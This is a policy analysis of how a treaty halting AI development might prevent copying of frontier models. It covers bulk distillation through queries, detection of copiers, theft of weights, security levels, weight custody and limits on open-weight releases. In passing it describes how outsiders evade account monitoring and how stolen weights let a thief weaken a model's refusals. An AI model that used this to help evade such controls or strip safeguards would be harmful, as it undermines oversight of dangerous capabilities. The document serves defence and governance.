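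Outsiders would still have a teacher model, because they can download an open-weight model and question it on their own hardware. Sixteen H100s have enough memory to run one built like DeepSeek-V3. Writing 800,000 solutions of 5,000 tokens each would take about 3 × 10^20 FLOP, or roughly two days on those chips, which run more slowly when generating text. Restricting access to closed models therefore withholds only the abilities that the best open-weight models lack.

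### Telling ordinary service from bulk copying

Under the MIRI draft, nearly all large sets of chips would sit in declared facilities, so inspectors would already be close to the computers that serve frontier models. Generating training data uses the same model and chips as answering customers, so inspectors couldn't tell the two apart by measuring power use. They would have to look at who receives the text and what it contains.

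Existing compute rules offer little basis for denying outsiders the outputs of frontier models. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compares the thresholds in the EU's AI Act, a revoked American order and the British government's emerging approach, and finds that none covers inference. Ansari also rates twenty ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of models. Fifteen already have a technical basis in commercial products, but they work only if the company running the model cooperates and the user has low or medium ability. None is adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. The ratings are Ansari's own, though a second rater checked seven and agreed exactly on five.

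If the company is honest, inspectors could mostly check that it does what the better companies already do. The American agencies advise watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, subscriptions whose use is out of proportion to their price, and individual accounts with the throughput of a large business. Anthropic looks for high volume in a few subjects, repetitive wording and coordinated timing. A treaty body could compare these signs across every provider in every member state, which no single company can do.

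But many honest customers also send repetitive requests at high volume. A bank may have a model read every loan application with the same instructions, and a software company may run one on every change to its code. Suppose a provider has a million customers who send such requests, and 100 of them are copiers. A detector that catches 95% of copiers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag 95 copiers and about 10,000 honest businesses. Fewer than one in a hundred flagged customers would be copiers. The provider would need people to investigate each case, or it would punish thousands of honest customers.

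AI companies could ask large customers what they do with the answers. Cloud providers could check the identity of customers who rent enough chips to train a model, an idea called "know your customer" after the rules for banks. Ansari notes that this is harder to apply to inference, where software sends enormous numbers of small requests, than to a few big customers who book chips for weeks. A threshold could reduce the work. If only customers who receive more than, for example, a billion tokens a year had to explain themselves, most people would be unaffected. But 24,000 accounts that share 32 billion tokens receive an average of 1.3 million each, about 1/750 of that threshold, so it is useful only after someone has worked out which accounts belong together.

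A dishonest provider would be much harder to police. Inspectors could compare the computing a facility uses for inference with the answers it bills customers for, and ask about any difference. But a data centre with 100,000 H100s, running a model with 200 billion active weights, could write all 32 billion tokens of the example dataset in about twenty minutes. That is about 0.004% of its yearly capacity, too little for any audit of computing time to detect. Inspectors could also control what leaves the building, but a company that serves millions of people sends out vast amounts of text, and the dataset would take up only about 130 gigabytes, which fits on a memory stick. A treaty would have to depend on whistleblowers to expose this kind of cheating, as it would for secret research.

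### Access for countries that do not join

The MIRI draft treats supervised access to AI as a reason to join, which implies that countries outside the agreement should get less. Safety is another argument for limiting their access, because nobody would inspect clusters or enforce the cap in a country that has not joined, and someone copying a model there would run less risk of being caught.

A complete ban would mainly affect ordinary people and businesses. China's experience suggests that organised copiers would still find resellers in countries with access, while schools and hospitals would be less likely to break the rules. A ban might also push a government that wanted AI badly enough to steal models or train its own, which the treaty exists to prevent. A small country with neither the chips nor the money could do neither and would go without.

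Negotiators could allow partial access. People in non-member countries could use the ordinary chat services, with limits on volume. Programmatic access, which lets software send thousands of requests, would be open only to verified organisations whose governments agreed to have them inspected. Narrow copying would still be possible, because a few patient users could ask 5,000 questions, but broad copying would be slower and more expensive.

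### The cost to honest users

Distillation is routine in the AI business, so rules against it can easily do harm. Helen Toner told a Senate committee in written testimony in April 2026 that Google distils its Gemini Flash models from larger Gemini models, and that academics commonly distil the big companies' models in their research, which the field mostly accepts as legitimate (Toner 2026). CNAS notes that OpenAI has sold tools that let business customers train small models on the outputs of its large ones. A treaty could license all of these uses, but a university group would then need permission for work that now takes an afternoon.

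Secretly giving suspected copiers lower-quality answers would be worse, because a wrongly suspected engineer might never know that the advice they paid full price for was flawed. A warning or a refusal would be fairer, but it would also alert real copiers, who could then switch accounts.

Monitoring also reduces users' privacy. Ansari points out that checking individual queries intrudes on people much more directly than checking training runs, and that the law lags behind the technology. People ask these models about their health, their marriages and their employers. Under a treaty, foreign inspectors might have some right to examine the monitoring system, and a government could use a search for copiers as an excuse to read what dissidents ask. Automatic screening that passes on only patterns of use, not the text, would reduce this danger but miss some copiers, since the content of requests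 is one of the best signs of copying.

Strict checks would be least burdensome if they covered only the most dangerous abilities. A treaty could require every provider to restrict these as OpenAI restricts GPT-6 Astra's cyber abilities, while leaving translation, homework and most office work alone. The line would be hard to draw, because harmless programming work can teach a student model to attack software. A rule strict enough to keep that skill from people copying the model would have to cover much of what programmers use these models for every day.

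## Can the weights of existing models be protected for decades?

Account checks, volume limits and hidden reasoning protect a model only while its owner holds every copy. Somebody who steals the weights gets around all three. The company has no account to close, and the thief can see the model's full reasoning, weaken its refusals with a little further training, and train other models on its probabilities for every possible next token, which most companies don't sell.

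*Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) explains why weights need more protection than a company's other secrets. The weights are the product of all the computation, data and research behind a model. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To use stolen weights, a thief needs only some chips and the model's architecture, which the structure of the weights may reveal.

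Theft does not raise the maximum capability of secret copies, since a stolen model is no better than the best models at the date of the halt. But a thief gets that capability immediately, whereas distillation takes time and is limited to a student small enough for a hidden cluster to train. The thief can use a model too large for that cluster to train, because running a model takes much less memory than training it. Thieves can also take models that a company has never let outsiders query.

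### Five levels of security

RAND's researchers interviewed about thirty experts from governments, security firms and AI companies, and listed 38 ways to gain access to a model's weights. These range from simple trickery to a military takeover, according to a RAND press release (2024). The researchers then defined five security levels by the kind of attacker each should usually stop.

| Level | Attackers | Examples of the measures |
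|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Access controls and regular software updates |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, with a record of the copies |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, terrorist groups, disgruntled employees | Access only through software that makes copying hard; two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four layers |
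| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network; eight layers |

RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach it. The experts largely agreed about the two lowest levels but not about the highest. Some believed SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others believed nothing could seriously hinder a great power that had made stealing a model its priority.

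### Where the companies stand

Companies do not publish their security levels. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve companies' policies and lists protection of weights among their shared elements, but a policy only states what a company intends to do, and it can change. In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026*, an outside assessment of the main developers, the Future of Life Institute urges Anthropic to reverse its retreat from earlier commitments to pause.

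*Closing the AI Security Gap* estimates that the leading companies are at about SL3, which is meant to stop criminals and insiders but not states. It also describes a breach at Anthropic in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group used a contractor's access to reach Claude Mythos Preview on the day its limited release began. Reaching a model is different from copying its weights, but attackers commonly do both through contractors who have too much access. *Security*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, mentions that some weights still sat on researchers' own laptops, which would fall short even of SL2.

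There are few known thefts of weights. RAND counted at least one case, arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had leaked, and cited leaks of models from Meta and Mistral. However, copying a file leaves the original in place, so a company may never notice. In January 2026 a federal jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Prosecutors had accused him of uploading more than 1,000 confidential files about the company's AI chips and software to his own account over a year. The Cipher Brief's *How China Built AI Dominance on Stolen American Silicon* reports that Google detected unauthorised uploads in December 2023, seven months after the period covered by the indictment. The case doesn't involve weights, but it suggests how long an insider can go unnoticed.

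Legislators know little more than the public about how secure model weights are. In autumn 2026 Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House of Representatives' China committee, wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI to ask about attempts to steal their weights and how they defend against theft. He warned that theft by China could erase the American lead and that theft by a hostile non-state group could endanger everyone, according to Alper's Reuters report, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*.

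The SL3 estimate may also be too optimistic, because RAND drew up its levels before any model could complete a simulated attack on a company network. RAND estimated that an amateur had less than a 20% chance of finding and exploiting a flaw in the software that runs a model, and that the most capable state had more than an 80% chance. A criminal group's chance with the help of a model like GPT-6 Astra would probably fall between those two. Stopping the same criminals may now take stronger measures than it did in 2024.

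### What changes when the best models stay the best

Stolen weights, like saved answers, would keep their value under a halt, and a thief could sell the same file repeatedly for decades.

Attackers would also have far longer to succeed. If p is the yearly chance that a thief gets the weights from any one site, the chance of at least one theft is

1 − (1 − p)^(sites × years)

If each site had a 1% chance of theft per year, an invented figure, twenty sites would have a 98% chance of at least one theft in twenty years. Two sites would have a 33% chance, or 4% if better security cut the yearly risk per site to 0.1%. These estimates assume that sites fail independently, which is optimistic when they run the same software. OpenSSL, which many servers use to encrypt internet traffic, had 21 serious flaws reported in nine years. At that rate there would be about 47 in twenty years, and RAND notes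 that capable attackers often know of a flaw years before anyone reports it.

On the other hand, a halt removes one of the main reasons companies don't secure their weights better, which is that strict security slows research. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of requirements for the highest security level. The requirements are meant to withstand attackers comparable to a thousand experts who spend years and up to $1 billion on one operation. Weights would stay in "enclaves", isolated sets of machines that run only approved code. Each enclave would occupy a single facility, and large transfers between enclaves would travel on encrypted physical media.

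Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this might make it infeasible to train one model across several distant sites. That would be a serious handicap for a company in a race but a minor one under a halt, when the largest training runs have stopped anyway. Some of RAND's experts wanted to limit access to a few dozen people, which others called infeasible or unjustified. Limiting access becomes easier when nobody is building a successor.

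The main difficulty is time, because suitable buildings and chips take years to design. The task force behind the standard wants companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029. If the estimate of SL3 is right, a halt at the end of 2026 would leave the best weights exposed to determined states for at least two years. Thieves would also learn from the negotiations that the weights were about to become more valuable. Barnett observes that weights may have left a company before anyone starts watching, and better security later would not bring them back.

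### Guarding a model that millions of people use

RAND's highest security level isolates weights from the outside world except when they are in production use. Its researchers doubted that anybody could use ordinary products to defend an internet-connected system against a determined state. The MIRI draft lets companies keep serving customers, so the weights most worth stealing would be on machines that constantly exchange data with the public.

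One defence is to limit how much data can leave the building. The best open-weight models take up about a terabyte, or 8 × 10^12 bits, while a token of text takes up around 32 bits. Suppose each user receives 30 tokens a second.

| Limit on outgoing data | People served at once | Time to smuggle out 1 terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit a second | about 1,000,000 | 2.2 hours |
| 1 megabit a second | about 1,000 | 3 months |
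| 100 kilobits a second | about 100 | 2.5 years |
| 10 kilobits a second | about 10 | 25 years |

A thief who filled the whole connection would be easy to notice. If the stolen data made up only 1% of the traffic, the theft would take a hundred times longer, but still only nine days for a service with a million simultaneous users. A bandwidth limit can therefore protect a model for decades if a few hundred researchers use it, but not if it is a popular chatbot. RAND's experts argued heatedly over whether such limits work at all and whether they would ruin legitimate use.

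Confidential computing might do more for popular models. The weights stay encrypted everywhere except inside the chip that uses them, so a hacker who controls the rest of the server cannot read them. RAND's experts overwhelmingly agreed that it was the right next step, though it was not ready for production in 2024. Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps in 2026. The protections in NVIDIA's Blackwell chips depend partly on a separate processor, and vendors do not claim that their commercial products withstand physical tampering, so guards and locked buildings would still matter.

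### Who should hold the weights?

A treaty could leave the storage of weights to the companies or impose rules on it. The possible rules differ in how much governments would have to trust each other.

| Option | Trust between governments | Benefit lost | Exposure to inspectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer sites | Little, since each state can act alone | Copies on customers' own machines | None |
| Declared and inspected storage | Moderate | Little | High, with foreign staff near the weights |
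| Offline storage of models not in service | Moderate | Little | Moderate |
| Custody by an international body | Very high | National control of the models | Complete |
| Deletion | Very high, since nobody can verify it | All use of the model | High, without a conclusive result |

The easiest improvement is to keep the weights at fewer sites. This would mean ending arrangements that let a bank or a ministry run a closed model on its own machines, and perhaps consolidating versions hosted by partner companies. The number of copies in use need not fall, because one large data centre could run thousands. Customers who chose these arrangements to keep their data in the building would lose that privacy.

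Requiring states to declare where weights are stored would copy arms control more closely. Scher and colleagues cite 97 chemical weapons production facilities that states declared and over 700 nuclear facilities that international inspectors monitor, and their draft requires states to register large chip clusters every 90 days. Inspectors could check that each declared site has adequate guards, seals and limits on outgoing data, but not that the list of sites is complete, because an undeclared copy could be on a hard drive in a safe. They also could not detect copying the way nuclear inspectors detect missing uranium, by weighing it, because copying a model leaves the original intact.

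Inspectors are also a security risk. An American company would have to admit Chinese staff to the building that holds its most valuable weights, and Chinese companies would have to admit Americans. Negotiators could reduce the danger by letting inspectors see the boundary (doors, cables, meters) but not the machines inside. Scher and colleagues would bar inspectors of training runs from removing data, but they would also entitle the treaty's technical body to copies of models trained in monitored runs. If companies distil frontier models in such runs, that body would gradually collect some of the world's best distilled models and become an obvious target for intelligence agencies. It could avoid this by testing the models where their owners keep them.

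Full custody would go further, with an international body holding the weights and running the models for everyone. A milder version would encrypt the weights with a key split between Washington and Beijing, so that neither could move a model alone. Either arrangement would make secret transfers to allies harder. But states would give up control of tools that their armies and industries use, and each could shut down the other's services by withholding its consent or its part of the key. Storing all the weights in one place would also allow a single theft to expose every model.

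Finding trustworthy staff would also be hard. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether private companies can vet people well enough for SL5 without government powers. An international body would need employees whom two rival governments both trust, and each government would suspect the other's nominees of spying.

*AI breakout time* proposed deleting the most dangerous models, which would leave none of their weights to protect if everybody complied. But Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. Ordinary training spreads copies over many chips and saves intermediate versions, and even tamper-proof records would not rule out that a developer had extracted the weights from the hardware. A government that deleted its best model might find that its rival had kept one.

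Even so, deletion by an honest owner has some value, because nobody can then steal the weights or query the model to copy it. But defenders lose their strongest tool for finding software flaws, and safety researchers lose the model most worth studying. Offline storage gives most of the same protection and lets the owner return to the model later. It would suit models that companies have trained but never released, since nobody outside depends on them. Deletion would make more sense for a model so dangerous that even one theft in several decades would be intolerable, provided that governments did not rely on their rivals having deleted theirs.

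For a treaty against superintelligence, spying between the United States and China matters less than it seems, since each has strong models of its own and neither could lawfully train a better one. It matters more if the country that steals a model keeps its copy in a badly guarded ministry or gives it to an ally. Thieves will target whoever has the weakest security, so a treaty against misuse would need a minimum level of security for everyone who has a dangerous model, with regular tests. SL3 might be a realistic minimum at the start, with SL5 required for the strongest models once it becomes possible.

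Protecting weights does not protect the methods behind them. In a follow-up to its 2024 study, RAND describes algorithmic insights as much harder to contain, because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. Someone with both the weights and the methods could more easily improve a stolen model, so a ban on research matters more if thefts are likely.

### Weights that are already public

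RAND's framework of security levels leaves out open-weight models because guarding one copy of a file is pointless when anybody can download it. A treaty could make websites take the files down, but a terabyte fits on an external hard drive, and enough people have copies to put them back. Every open-weight model released before a halt would remain available as a teacher and as a base for student models. The treaty could still limit large-scale further training of these models, but not small distillation runs.

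The estimate of 50 to 100 models above 10^24 FLOP includes closed models and dates from mid-2025. Nobody seems to have published a newer count, but the total has certainly risen. Two open models released since then, Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, each took more than 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train by Epoch AI's estimates.

The value of guarding closed weights also depends on how good the public ones are. If the best open-weight model at the start of a halt were as good as the best closed model, spending billions on SL5 would protect almost nothing. In late 2026 open-weight models trailed by only months, but in that time the best models went from failing on a hardened network to succeeding every time. Security would therefore be worth most if a halt began before an open-weight release closed that gap.

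### Should a treaty stop releases before it takes force?

Negotiating a treaty takes years, and any developer could publish a stronger model in the meantime. A rule that covers only training would still let a company publish models it had trained before the halt. Barnett considers the release of a catastrophically dangerous model almost impossible to reverse and argues that governments should act early. An approaching deadline might also encourage developers to publish while they still could.

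One argument against restriction is that American businesses already use Chinese open-weight models widely. House Homeland Security Committee (2026) investigators, working with the House committee on China, found this and also found that much of the use is hard to track. Companies choose these models because they cost less, perform nearly as well as the best closed models and are easy to adapt. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that Airbnb uses Alibaba's models in customer support, and that Anysphere built the main model of its coding tool Cursor on one from Moonshot. Smalley (2026), in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, reports the committees' warning that replacing the models later could take years and cost taxpayers billions.

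That warning concerns dependence on China, and the committees propose building an American alternative and banning Chinese models from federal systems. An American open-weight model strong enough to compete would also permanently add to the supply of base models and teachers. The committees describe open releases as a deliberate Chinese strategy for expanding influence. A treaty would therefore require China to give up a policy that is working and the United States to abandon its response, before either has received anything in return.

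Restricting releases would also concentrate power. During a halt that lasted decades, the few companies and governments with closed models would keep the best AI, and everyone else would have to accept their prices and rules. A country with no AI industry can run an open-weight model without fear that a foreign company will withdraw it. Outside researchers can also examine its weights for hidden flaws. Scher and colleagues list concentration of power among the problems a halt should give governments time to solve, and a general ban on releases could make it worse.

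The rule would be easier to enforce than it looks. One release anywhere would defeat it, but only a handful of developers can build a model good enough to matter, and most of them are in the United States and China. Those two governments could cover nearly all of these developers by agreement. An employee could still publish the weights anonymously, so the rule would depend on the same security measures that protect against theft.

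A narrow standstill would answer many of these complaints. From the day they sign, governments could forbid the release of any model that is substantially better at cyberattacks or biological work than the best open-weight model already available. Developers could still publish everything else, including translation models, small models and most improvements in cost. A release below the existing open level gives attackers little that they can't already download. Developers would have to submit models for testing before publishing them, and the test would have to measure abilities rather than training compute, since a small distilled model can be dangerous even if it took little compute to train.

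Tests can miss abilities that later fine-tuning brings out, so the standstill would need a margin for error. Governments could let verified hospitals, universities and companies run stronger models under licence, but every additional holder is another place the weights could be stolen from. Barnett notes that authorities might stop weights from spreading beyond a small group, but would find it extremely difficult to verify that nobody had passed on a copy. Licences would therefore suit models whose leak would do limited harm, and the most dangerous models would have to stay with their owners.
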